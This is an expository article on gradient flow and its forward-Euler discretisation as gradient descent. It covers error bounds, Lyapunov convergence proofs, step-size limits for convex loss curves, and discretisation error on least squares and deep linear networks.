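# Continuous-time limits of learning algorithms: from discrete updates to flows and back by forward Euler

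## Learning updates, flows and the forward-Euler step

A learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in discrete steps. Its continuous-time limit is the differential equation obtained as the steps become infinitely short and frequent. This equation defines a flow, which moves the parameters along a smooth curve from any starting point. Calculus applies directly to such curves, and Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2023), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, remark that convergence proofs are often much simpler to write in continuous time. Conversely, a numerical method for differential equations turns a flow back into an algorithm. The simplest such method, from Leonhard Euler's calculus textbook of 1768–1770, turns the flow of gradient descent back into gradient descent.

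Orvieto and Lucchi (2019), in *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms*, trace the connection between discrete updates and flows back to at least 1958. Work by Weijie Su and colleagues on Nesterov's accelerated gradient method revived it in the 2010s. An algorithm run on a computer takes finite steps, so it differs from the flow, and only some properties proved for the flow also hold for the algorithm.

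### The gradient and the shape of the loss

Let x be the list of parameters and f(x) the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed in 1847, moves the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

The positive number η is the step size, called the learning rate in machine learning. The method's results depend on η and on the shape of f, which a few standard assumptions describe.

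A differentiable function is convex if f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. A function is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, so that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The function |x| is not L-smooth for any L, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Strong convexity, with constant μ > 0, adds a margin to convexity: the graph must rise above each tangent plane by at least (μ/2)‖y − x‖². Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, puts smoothness and strong convexity into one line:

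(μ/2)‖y − x‖² ≤ f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x) ≤ (L/2)‖y − x‖²

The gap between the function and its tangent plane thus lies between two parabolas. If f has second derivatives, the same condition means that all eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, lie between μ and L. These eigenvalues are the curvatures of f along its principal directions. Neural network losses are generally not convex, let alone strongly convex, which is one reason we cannot determine what happens in deep learning from results for well-behaved functions alone.

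### From a step to a flow and back

Subtract xₖ from both sides of the gradient descent update and divide by η:

(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/η = −∇f(xₖ)

Now assign the time t = kη to step k, and suppose that a smooth curve x(t) runs through the iterates. The left side is then (x(t + η) − x(t))/η, the difference quotient of elementary calculus. As η shrinks to zero it becomes a derivative, and the update becomes gradient flow:

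dx/dt = −∇f(x)

With step size η, reaching time t takes t/η updates. If f is L-smooth, exactly one solution starts from each point and it exists for all time, by a standard existence theorem that Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) use as their starting point in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*. The assumption that a smooth curve runs through the iterates is only a heuristic, which the error estimates below replace with a proof.

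To get from the gradient flow back to a discrete update, we approximate the solution over a short time η by its tangent, x(t + η) ≈ x(t) + η·dx/dt = x(t) − η∇f(x(t)). Forward Euler, also known as explicit Euler, uses this approximation to compute the next point. This is exactly the gradient descent update, with η now also the length of time that one step covers. For a general flow dx/dt = g(x), forward Euler is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ηg(xₖ).

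Implicit Euler uses the velocity at the end of the step instead of the start. For gradient flow this gives xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ₊₁), where the unknown point appears on both sides. García Trillos, Hosseini and Sanz-Alonso (2023), in *From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows*, define the step as the minimiser of f(x) + ‖x − xₖ‖²/(2η). This objective equals f(xₖ) at the old point xₖ, so the new loss cannot exceed the old one, whatever the step size and whether or not f is smooth. However, each step requires solving a new optimisation problem.

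Semi-implicit Euler, or symplectic Euler, needs a flow with two sets of variables. Take a ball with position q and velocity v that rolls over the loss surface with friction α, so that dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −αv − ∇f(q). With a time step h, the method updates the velocity first and then moves the position with the new velocity:

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − h(αvₖ + ∇f(qₖ)), qₖ₊₁ = qₖ + hvₖ₊₁

Eliminating v gives qₖ₊₁ = qₖ + (1 − αh)(qₖ − qₖ₋₁) − h²∇f(qₖ). This is the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous move to each gradient step. Orvieto and Lucchi cite it as the standard example of a semi-implicit scheme in optimisation. The step size η, which multiplies the gradient, equals h² here, so each step covers a time √η rather than η.

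### A parabola with curvature 10

Almost everything that can go wrong with a finite step can happen in one dimension. An example is f(x) = ½Sx² with S = 10, which has gradient 10x and curvature 10 everywhere, so L = μ = 10. Gradient flow is dx/dt = −10x, with solution x(t) = x(0)exp(−10t). The solution decays towards the minimum at zero from any starting point and never crosses it.

Gradient descent gives xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 10ηxₖ = (1 − 10η)xₖ. Each step multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − 10η, which determines whether the iterates converge and whether they alternate in sign.

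| Step size η | Gradient descent multiplies x by | Flow over the same time multiplies x by | Gradient descent after 20 steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.00000095 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.12 | 6.7 |

The iterates converge exactly when the multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < η < 2/S, or 0 < η < 0.2 here. When η is between 1/S and 2/S, each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it than the last. When η exceeds 2/S, each step crosses the minimum and lands farther away. The flow's values shrink steadily down the table, which would make η = 0.21 look like the best choice. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) state in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* that gradient flow cannot explain any behaviour that depends on η, because η does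 not appear in it.

Forward Euler causes the divergence, not the flow. Implicit Euler on the same parabola multiplies x by 1/(1 + 10η) at each step. This factor is 0.32 at η = 0.21 and stays between 0 and 1 for every positive η.

With many parameters, a quadratic loss splits into separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The error along a direction with curvature λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the step size, and the smallest then determines how many steps convergence takes. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, a step size of 0.19 is nearly the largest allowed, but it shrinks the error in the flat direction by only 1.9% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 120 steps. The same threshold appears in neural network training as a sharpness near 2/η, although there the curvature changes as the weights move.

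### Error after one step and after many

The local error is the gap between algorithm and flow after one step from a common point. By Taylor's theorem it is at most ½η² times the largest acceleration of the flow during the step. Differentiating dx/dt = −∇f(x) shows that the acceleration is ∇²f(x)∇f(x). Orvieto and Lucchi bound the local error by ½ℓLη² when the gradient's length never exceeds ℓ along the path. On the parabola, starting from x = 1 with η = 0.05, the bound is 0.125 and the true error is 0.107. Halving the step reduces the true error to 0.029, roughly a quarter of its previous value.

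The global error is the gap that has built up by some later time T. Getting there takes T/η steps, each with an error of order η², which suggests a total of order η. Simple addition is too optimistic, though, because later steps can magnify earlier errors. For an L-smooth loss, one gradient step stretches the distance between two points by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. Carrying that factor through all T/η steps gives the bound

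global error at time T ≤ ½ℓη(exp(LT) − 1)

For a fixed T, the bracket is constant, so the error is proportional to η. On the parabola, the flow from x = 1 reaches 0.368 at time 0.1. The error of gradient descent at that time is 0.118 with η = 0.05, 0.051 with η = 0.025 and 0.024 with η = 0.0125.

### Which guarantees can carry over

This bound guarantees that, for any smooth loss and a small enough step, the algorithm stays close to the path over a fixed time. Elkabetz and Cohen show that how small the step must be depends mainly on how close to convex the loss is around the path.

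A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases along the motion, so it can be used to prove stability or a rate of convergence without solving the equation. For gradient flow, the loss f is itself a Lyapunov function, since the chain rule gives df/dt = ∇f·dx/dt = −‖∇f‖². Weissmann quotes a general theorem for a function V that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and unbounded far away. If V also strictly decreases along the motion everywhere except at the resting point, every path converges to that point.

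The chain rule is not available for finite steps. A Taylor expansion of the loss gives its change per unit of time in one gradient step:

(f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ))/η = −‖∇f‖² + (η/2)∇f·∇²f∇f + …

Gradient flow reproduces the first term but not the second, and *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness* (2025) gives this omission as the reason to look for better flows. On the parabola the two terms are exact and add up to −100x²(1 − 5η), which changes sign at η = 0.2, so the loss decreases only when η < 0.2. For a general L-smooth loss, the corresponding condition is η < 2/L. Elaborate Lyapunov functions are harder to carry over to discrete time. According to *Continuized Nesterov Acceleration for Non-Convex Optimization* (2025), the usual practice is to build a discrete Lyapunov function that imitates the continuous one and then prove again that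 it decreases, which is technically harder because differentiation is no longer possible. *Convergence Analysis via ODE Approach for Convex Optimization with Linear Equality Constraints* (2026) describes a framework of "weak discrete gradients" that makes some of this work reusable by translating continuous Lyapunov proofs into discrete guarantees in the cases it covers.

Proving a convergence rate requires more than showing that f decreases. It is enough to find a growing function γ for which γ(t)(f(x(t)) − f*) never increases, where f* is the minimum of f. The gap f(x(t)) − f* then shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ(t). If f is μ-strongly convex, then ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), so we can take γ(t) = exp(2μt), and the gap shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt).

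Convergence rates in continuous time, however, depend on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. The flow dx/dt = −1000x follows the same path as dx/dt = −10x a hundred times faster, but forward Euler diverges for steps beyond η = 0.002 instead of 0.2, so the best achievable progress per step is the same. Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*, show that rescaling time nonlinearly brings no benefit either. On convex functions, the gap between f(x) and its minimum shrinks at the rate 1/t under gradient flow and 1/t² under the rescaled flow dx/dt = −t∇f(x), but stable discretisation of the rescaled flow requires ever shorter steps, which cancel the gain. Their argument covers methods that, like forward Euler, are stable only for a limited range of steps. Implicit Euler does not have this limit, but it requires solving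 an equation at each step.

A forward Euler step disrupts conserved quantities more easily than decreasing ones. A frictionless spring, dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −q, keeps q² + v² constant, so the point (q, v) circles the origin. One forward Euler step multiplies q² + v² by exactly 1 + η². A quantity that falls at a rate of order one still falls despite an error of order η if η is small enough, but any error breaks an exact equality, so no positive step size conserves q² + v² here. Semi-implicit Euler, updating velocity first, exactly preserves q² + v² − ηqv, whose level curves are slightly squashed circles for small η.

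The spring also shows that a small error over a fixed time does not imply a small error in the long run. With η = 0.01, forward Euler increases q² + v² by 1% by time 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 by time 1,000. The error bound still holds, but it guarantees only that, for each T, a small enough step size keeps the error small up to time T. Long-run behaviour concerns a fixed η as T grows without limit, and exp(LT) then makes the bound arbitrarily large.

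Whether errors grow like that depends on the loss. Orvieto and Lucchi show that near a saddle, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, the gap between gradient descent and the flow blows up even when both start at the same point. Under strong convexity, with η at most 1/L, each step shrinks old errors while adding a new one, and the gap stays bounded for all time. Gradient descent and the flow can also converge to the same point without staying close along the way. On the parabola with η = 0.19, gradient descent jumps from 1 to −0.9 while the flow moves from 1 to 0.15, and both converge to zero.

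## Gradient descent on smooth convex functions

Gradient descent matches the 1/t rate of gradient flow on convex functions if its step size is small enough, and nearly the same proof works for both. From here on, f is convex and L-smooth, and x* is a point where f attains its minimum f*.

### One proof, with and without steps

Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2024), in *Accelerated optimization algorithms and ordinary differential equations*, use a Lyapunov function that combines the loss with the distance to the minimum:

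V(t) = t(f(x(t)) − f*) + ½‖x(t) − x*‖²

At time zero only the distance counts. The weight on the loss gap then grows with t, so if V never increases, the gap has to shrink. Differentiating V and substituting dx/dt = −∇f gives

dV/dt = (f − f*) − ∇f·(x − x*) − t‖∇f‖²

By convexity, the tangent plane at x lies below the graph at x*, so f* ≥ f + ∇f·(x* − x). The first two terms therefore add up to at most zero, which leaves dV/dt ≤ −t‖∇f‖², as *Existence results on Lagrange multiplier approach for gradient flows* (2021) also derives. Since V never increases, t(f − f*) ≤ V(t) ≤ V(0), and so

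f(x(t)) − f* ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2t)

For gradient descent, replace t by kη:

Vₖ = kη(f(xₖ) − f*) + ½‖xₖ − x*‖²

Expanding the square after one step gives

½‖xₖ₊₁ − x*‖² = ½‖xₖ − x*‖² − η∇f(xₖ)·(xₖ − x*) + ½η²‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

The last term is half the squared length of the step. It has no counterpart in the flow, and it pushes V up. Applying convexity exactly as before leaves

Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ ≤ (k + 1)η(f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ)) + ½η²‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

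To keep V from rising, the fall in the loss must outweigh the extra term. The upper parabola in the definition of smoothness shows how far the loss falls at least. Setting y = xₖ₊₁ there gives the descent inequality:

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η(1 − ½ηL)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

If η ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least ½. The first term in the bound on Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ is then at most −½(k + 1)η²‖∇f(xₖ)‖², which absorbs the extra term and leaves −½kη²‖∇f(xₖ)‖². So Vₖ never increases, and

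f(xₖ) − f* ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2kη)

This is the flow's bound at time t = kη.

The proof for gradient descent needs the smoothness constant L, which the proof for gradient flow does not use. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) gives the non-smooth example |x| + max{0, x}, which has slope −1 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Gradient descent with step size η, started at −η/4, jumps to 3η/4, and the loss rises sixfold, from η/4 to 3η/2. This happens for every positive η because the function has the same shape around zero at every scale.

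### What the condition η ≤ 1/L is for

The condition matters only in the early steps. For a general step size, the two inequalities combine to

Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ ≤ −η²‖∇f(xₖ)‖²((k + 1)(1 − ½ηL) − ½)

At k = 0 the outer bracket is ½(1 − ηL), so the proof needs η ≤ 1/L. Later the loss gap has more weight in V, and any step size below 2/L eventually keeps V from rising. With η = 1.9/L, for example, V cannot rise from the tenth step onward, but it can rise earlier. On f(x) = ½x² with η = 1.9 and x₀ = 1, V climbs from 0.5 to 1.85 over four steps before falling. The 1/k rate still holds, with a larger constant. Weissmann accordingly describes η ≤ 1/L as convenient for the proof, not as the largest range for convergence, and Dobson and colleagues point to a more sophisticated Lyapunov function that covers step sizes from 1/L up to 2/L.

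The same argument works for other discretisations of the flow. *A new unified framework for designing convex optimization methods* (2023) replaces the gradient with a general substitute and shows that Vₖ never increases if η ≤ 1/(2α), where α measures how far the substitute falls short of the convexity inequality. For forward Euler, α is L/2, which recovers the condition η ≤ 1/L. For implicit Euler, α is zero, so the step size has no limit.

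The search for functions like V can also be made mechanical. *A systematic approach to Lyapunov analyses of continuous-time models in convex optimization* (2022) checks a candidate by maximising its derivative over all convex functions and all paths of the flow. The candidate works if the maximum is not positive.

### How tight the bounds are

Neither bound is the best possible. For the flow, Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, adds a gradient term and considers

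t²‖∇f‖² + 2t(f − f*) + ‖x − x*‖²

This quantity never increases either, and it gives f − f* ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4t), half the earlier bound. This bound cannot be improved, because for any time T and starting distance R, it is attained by the function that is zero for negative x and has slope R/(2T) for positive x. The flow starting at x = R reaches x = R/2 at time T, where the loss is R²/(4T), equal to the bound.

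For gradient descent, Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle conjectured the exact worst case from numerical evidence, and Kim (2024), in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, proved it:

f(xₖ) − f* ≤ (L/2)‖x₀ − x*‖² × max{1/(1 + 2kηL), (1 − ηL)²ᵏ}

*Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent* (2024) proves a companion bound on the gradient norm, with the same two-part factor, for all step sizes between 0 and 2/L.

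The first part of the maximum comes from a function that is quadratic near its minimum and linear farther out, where the gradient is small and the iterates make slow progress. With t = kη, this part is ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4t + 2/L). The flow's bound, ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4t), is slightly larger because it also covers convex functions with arbitrarily sharp bends. The second part comes from the parabola ½Lx², on which long steps overshoot the minimum.

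For 20 steps at η = 1/L, the Lyapunov proof guarantees a gap of at most L‖x₀ − x*‖²/40, while the exact formula gives a denominator of 82. The best constant step for 20 iterations is about 1.90/L, which is close to the instability threshold at 2/L and well outside the range of the Lyapunov proof. At that step, the two parts of the maximum are equal and the denominator is about 154. At 1.95/L, the denominator drops to about 16.

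When f is also μ-strongly convex, Chewi bounds the loss gap for the flow by μ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2(exp(μt) − 1)). The bound for gradient descent with η ≤ 1/L is the same, except that (1 − μη)⁻ᵏ replaces exp(μt).

How one controls the second-order term can matter a great deal, however. Under the flow, the distance between two solutions shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μt). For gradient descent from two points x and y, the corresponding calculation produces an extra term η²‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖². Bounding the gradient difference by L‖y − x‖ is correct but wasteful. It leads to a step size of μ/L² and a number of steps proportional to κ², where κ = L/μ is the condition number. A better inequality, known as cocoercivity, is

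‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ L(∇f(y) − ∇f(x))·(y − x)

The sharper argument allows η = 1/L and a number of steps proportional to κ. With κ = 100, the cruder argument gives a step count a hundred times larger for the same algorithm. A theorem can therefore require a small step size because of how it was proved, even when the algorithm doesn't need one.

### Whether progress can speed up

A falling loss can level off for a while before dropping sharply, and a user may stop training during the plateau. Barzilai and colleagues ask when this cannot happen. They plot the loss f(xₖ) against k, join the points by straight lines and ask whether the resulting curve is convex. It is convex exactly when each step lowers the loss by no more than the previous step did.

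When gradient descent runs on a non-convex function, the curve of function values over iterations is not guaranteed to be convex, since gradient descent started near a maximum moves slowly at first and then accelerates. For convex functions, one might expect the curve to be convex whenever the method converges.

For the flow, it always is. If f has second derivatives, differentiating the loss twice along the path gives

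d²f/dt² = 2∇f·∇²f∇f ≥ 0

because a convex function has no negative curvature. An L-smooth function need not have second derivatives everywhere, and there Barzilai and colleagues prove the result for the flow by way of the algorithm. They join successive iterates by straight segments and follow the loss along the resulting path. Within a segment the loss is convex because f is. At a corner, cocoercivity shows that the slope of the loss does not become steeper, provided η ≤ 1/L. As η shrinks to zero these paths converge to the flow, and a limit of convex curves is convex.

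For gradient descent itself, they prove that the loss curve is convex for every η up to 1.75/L. The proof starts from a sharpened form of the tangent-plane inequality:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖²/(2L)

Chewi derives it from the descent inequality. Subtracting the linear function ∇f(x)·y from f(y) gives a convex function whose minimum is at x. One gradient step from y with step size 1/L lowers this function by at least ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so its value at y must exceed its minimum by at least that amount.

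Write g₀, g₁ and g₂ for the gradients at three successive iterates. The sharpened inequality, applied to three pairs of these points, gives

f(x₀) − f(x₁) ≥ ηg₀·g₁ + ‖g₀ − g₁‖²/(2L)

f(x₂) − f(x₁) ≥ −η‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂ − g₁‖²/(2L)

f(x₂) − f(x₀) ≥ −η‖g₀‖² − ηg₀·g₁ + ‖g₂ − g₀‖²/(2L)

Multiply these by 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2 and add. The left sides combine to f(x₀) − 2f(x₁) + f(x₂), which is the first drop in the loss minus the second. The right sides combine to

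(7/(8L) − η/2)‖g₁ − g₀‖² + ‖g₂ − ½g₁ − ½g₀‖²/(2L)

Both terms are non-negative as long as η ≤ 7/(4L), or 1.75/L.

As *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) recounts, the first version of the paper proved convexity only for step sizes up to 1/L, although it already contained the counterexample beyond 1.75/L. Given that version, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 Pro proved convexity up to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. Its proof uses plain convexity to bound the second drop by η‖g₁‖², which discards gradient-difference terms that the weighted sum keeps. The second version of the paper used the weighted sum to reach 1.75/L, and OpenAI's internal models also derived this limit when given only the question.

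### A loss that falls by 0.50 and then by 1.08

Beyond 1.75/L the guarantee fails. The counterexample, with L = 1, is a parabola that turns into a straight line:

f(x) = ½x² for x ≤ 1, and f(x) = x − ½ for x > 1

The slopes match at x = 1, so f is convex and 1-smooth. Gradient descent starts at x₀ = −1.8 with η = 1.9. The slope there is −1.8, so the first step goes to −1.8 + 3.42 = 1.62, across the minimum and onto the straight part. The slope is now 1, and the second step goes to 1.62 − 1.9 = −0.28. The table compares this run with one on the full parabola ½x².

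| Iterate | Position | Slope | Loss | Drop from previous loss | Loss on the full parabola | Drop on the full parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.80 | −1.80 | 1.62 | – | 1.62 | – |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Nearly half of the first step's length lies beyond the minimum. On the full parabola, the second step would overshoot by almost as much, since the slope at 1.62 would be 1.62. The straight part caps the slope at 1, which makes the second step about the right length. With the same function and starting point, the loss curve is non-convex for every η strictly between 1.75 and 2, although the loss still falls at every step and converges to its minimum. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether the drops in loss can grow over several steps in a row.

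The effect occurs only when the curvature changes. On a quadratic, the loss is a sum of terms that each shrink by a constant factor (1 − ηλ)² per step, where λ is the curvature in one direction. Le (2025) notes in *Convexity of Optimization Curves* that this loss curve stays convex for step sizes up to the stability threshold of 2/L, so experiments on quadratics alone would never reveal the limit at 1.75/L.

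### Gradient norms

In the table, the size of the slope falls at every step, from 1.80 to 1.00, 0.28 and 0.25. Barzilai and colleagues prove that this always happens for η up to and including 2/L. Cocoercivity, applied to two successive iterates, gives g₀·(g₁ − g₀) ≤ −‖g₁ − g₀‖²/(ηL). Substituting this into the expansion of ‖g₁‖² around g₀ yields

‖g₁‖² ≤ ‖g₀‖² − (2/(ηL) − 1)‖g₁ − g₀‖²

and the bracket is non-negative exactly when η ≤ 2/L.

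Under gradient flow, the slope of the loss curve is −‖∇f‖², so the curve is convex exactly when the gradient norm never increases. With finite steps, the gradient norm can shrink while the loss curve is not convex, because the drop in the loss depends on the slope along the whole step, not just at its start. In the counterexample, extrapolating from the initial rates gives drops of η‖g₀‖² = 6.16 and η‖g₁‖² = 1.90, but the actual drops increase from 0.50 to 1.08.

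### Inexact gradients, local curvature and other methods

Le's paper, a follow-up from September 2025, shows that errors in the gradient can make the loss curve non-convex however small the step. Suppose each computed gradient is off by at most a fraction δ of its true length. On a parabola, let the first gradient be too small by that fraction and the second too large. For tiny steps, the first drop in loss is then proportional to 1 − δ and the second to 1 + δ, so the second is larger and the curve is not convex. With L = 1, x₀ = 1, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the drops are 0.0090 and 0.0107. The loss still falls, but no positive step size guarantees a convex curve for all such errors, because shrinking η removes the discretisation error but not the relative error in the gradient.

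Le also proposes a local version of the 1.75/L result. A function may curve sharply in places that gradient descent never visits, so Le replaces L with L_eff, a bound on the curvature over the region where the loss is no higher than at the start. For example, the curvature of x⁴/12 is x², which has no global bound, but starting at x = 1 gives L_eff = 1 and a step-size limit of 1.75.

The proof shows that the iterates stay inside this region and then applies the global theorem there, but the second step has a gap. The global theorem relies on the sharpened tangent-plane inequality, and *On the Properties of Convex Functions over Open Sets* (Drori, 2018) shows that this inequality can fail when a function is convex and smooth only on an open convex region. It does hold for points close enough together. In one dimension the gap is easy to close, because extending the function linearly beyond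 the ends of the interval keeps it convex and smooth. In higher dimensions the local limit needs a further argument.

Using the gradients differently can also make the loss curve non-convex at modest step sizes. Le considers a method that subtracts, besides the usual η∇f(xₖ), the latest change in the gradient multiplied by 1/L − η. On the parabola ½x² with η = 0.75, starting at rest from x = 1, the iterates are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625, so the loss stays constant on the second step and falls again on the third.

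Implicit Euler, by contrast, keeps the loss curve convex for every step size. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) list this in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* among conjectures that GPT-5 generated along with purported proofs, but warn that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. This claim is easy to confirm. Let h₁ and h₂ be the gradients at the ends of two successive implicit steps. By convexity, the loss drops by at least η‖h₁‖² in the first step and by at most ηh₁·h₂ in the second. Convexity also implies that ‖h₂‖ ≤ ‖h₁‖, so the second drop cannot exceed the first.

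The warning was justified, though, because another theorem on the list is false. The theorem is that the average of the losses under forward and implicit Euler forms a convex curve for any step size and any two starting points. If implicit Euler starts at the minimum, it stays there, so the average is half the loss of gradient descent plus a constant. The counterexample above shows that this curve need not be convex.

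### A separate limit for each property

Gradient flow has all of these properties on every smooth convex function. Gradient descent loses them one at a time as the step size grows, so a step size small enough for convergence may still be too large for some of the other properties to hold.

| Property of the flow | Step sizes for which gradient descent shares it |
|---|---|
| V never increases | Proved for η ≤ 1/L; can fail at 1.9/L |
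| The loss is convex along the path, including the segments between iterates | η ≤ 1/L |
| The loss curve, plotted step by step, is convex | η ≤ 1.75/L |
| The loss falls until it reaches the minimum | η < 2/L |
| The gradient norm never increases | η ≤ 2/L |

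## Gradient descent on least squares and deep linear networks: how long it follows the flow

The results for smooth convex functions concern losses and gradients, and can hold even when gradient descent and the flow are far apart. Many results about deep learning describe the flow's path, such as which of many minima it reaches. Applying these results to gradient descent requires a bound on the distance between the two paths. The classical bound grows exponentially with time, but a sharper one depends only on the negative curvature along the flow's path.

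### The classical bound

The classical bound on the global error at time T, ½ℓη(exp(LT) − 1), where ℓ is the largest gradient length along the path, comes from a recursion for the gap eₖ = ‖xₖ − x(kη)‖. Each step stretches the old gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL and adds a local error of at most ½ℓLη²:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL)eₖ + ½ℓLη²

Since e₀ = 0, applying this k times gives a geometric sum equal to ½ℓη((1 + ηL)ᵏ − 1). Because 1 + ηL ≤ exp(ηL), the sum is at most the classical bound at T = kη.

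The argument is a discrete form of Grönwall's inequality. The continuous-time version is that if u(0) = 0 and du/dt ≤ au + b with a > 0, then u(t) ≤ (b/a)(exp(at) − 1). The derivative of exp(−at)u(t) is at most b·exp(−at), and integrating from 0 to t gives the bound.

### Least squares

Least squares fits a linear model by choosing coefficients β that minimise ‖y − Xβ‖²/(2n), where X holds the features of n examples and y the values to predict. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) compares gradient flow, started at β = 0 and stopped before convergence, with ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on the size of the coefficients. At time t, the flow's expected squared error in the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty strength 1/t.

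To transfer such results to gradient descent, they use the classical bound. For η < 1/s_max and every k up to K,

‖βₖ − β(kη)‖ ≤ (η‖Xᵀy‖/(2n))(exp(Kηs_max) − 1)

Here s_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian XᵀX/n, replaces L, and ‖Xᵀy‖/n is the norm of the initial gradient.

On least squares, the true gap between gradient descent and the flow is easy to compute. Let s be an eigenvalue of the Hessian, and let b be the solution's coordinate along the corresponding eigenvector. Along that eigenvector, the flow reaches (1 − exp(−skη))b at time kη, and gradient descent reaches (1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ)b after k steps. The table uses two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, b = 1 in both, and η = 0.1.

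| Steps | Time | True gap | Classical bound | Bound using convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0016 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 1,100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00018 | 1.3 × 10⁴² | 5 |

The starting point is 1.41 away from the solution. The classical bound exceeds that distance at step 34, when gradient descent has covered about 3% of the slow direction, and is useless from then on. The true gap peaks at 0.019 around step 10. Reducing the classical bound to 0.1 at time 100 would require a step size of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

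The bound is this loose because the factor 1 + ηL allows for every step amplifying earlier errors. On a convex loss with η ≤ 1/L, no step amplifies them, so the local errors add up to at most ½ℓLηT by time T, which gives the last column of the table. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves this linear bound for a convex classification loss on which ℓ is at most 1. Under this bound, η = 0.002 is small enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at time 100. The bound still overestimates the gap in the example, where each step shrinks earlier errors and the gradient gets smaller over time.

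### Only negative curvature magnifies errors

The same idea works without convexity. Gradient steps from two points x and y end up (I − ηH)(x − y) apart, where H is the average Hessian on the segment between them. If the eigenvalues of H lie between −m and L, and η ≤ 1/L, the step stretches the distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηm. Repeating the geometric sum gives

eₖ ≤ ½ℓLη(exp(mkη) − 1)/m

The exponent now contains m, the size of the most negative curvature, instead of L. As m goes to zero, the bound becomes the linear one. If f is μ-strongly convex, the same sum stays below ½ℓLη/μ for all time.

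Elkabetz and Cohen let m vary along the path. Their m(t) must be at least as large as the negative of every Hessian eigenvalue within distance ε of the flow's position at time t. Gradient descent then stays within ε of the flow up to time T if, for every t up to T,

η < ε / (βγ ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(r)dr) ds)

where β is the largest curvature, in absolute value, and γ the largest gradient length within ε of the path. A short stretch of negative curvature therefore costs only a constant factor. If the curvature stays at −m throughout, the permitted step shrinks exponentially with T, and Elkabetz and Cohen construct an example in which it has to.

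### Why deep linear networks are easier than they look

A deep linear network multiplies its input by n weight matrices, so its output is Wₙ⋯W₁x. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not jointly convex in the matrices, which makes it a common test case for theories of deep learning. With three or more layers, the Hessian of the loss can have arbitrarily negative eigenvalues.

A network with three layers of one weight each and loss f = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² shows this. If all three weights equal 0.46, their product is 0.1 and the most negative curvature is −0.70. If w₃ = 100 and the other two weights are 0.032, the product and the loss are the same, but the curvature is −70 in the direction that raises w₁ and w₂ together.

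Gradient flow from a small starting point avoids such lopsided weights. The squares w₁², w₂² and w₃² all change at the same rate, so their differences never change, and weights that start near zero stay nearly equal in size. For matrices, the conserved quantities are Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ. Elkabetz and Cohen show that, for a network with one output, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue along such a path is then no lower than about

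−(n − 1) × ‖gradient with respect to the product‖ × ‖product‖^(1 − 2/n)

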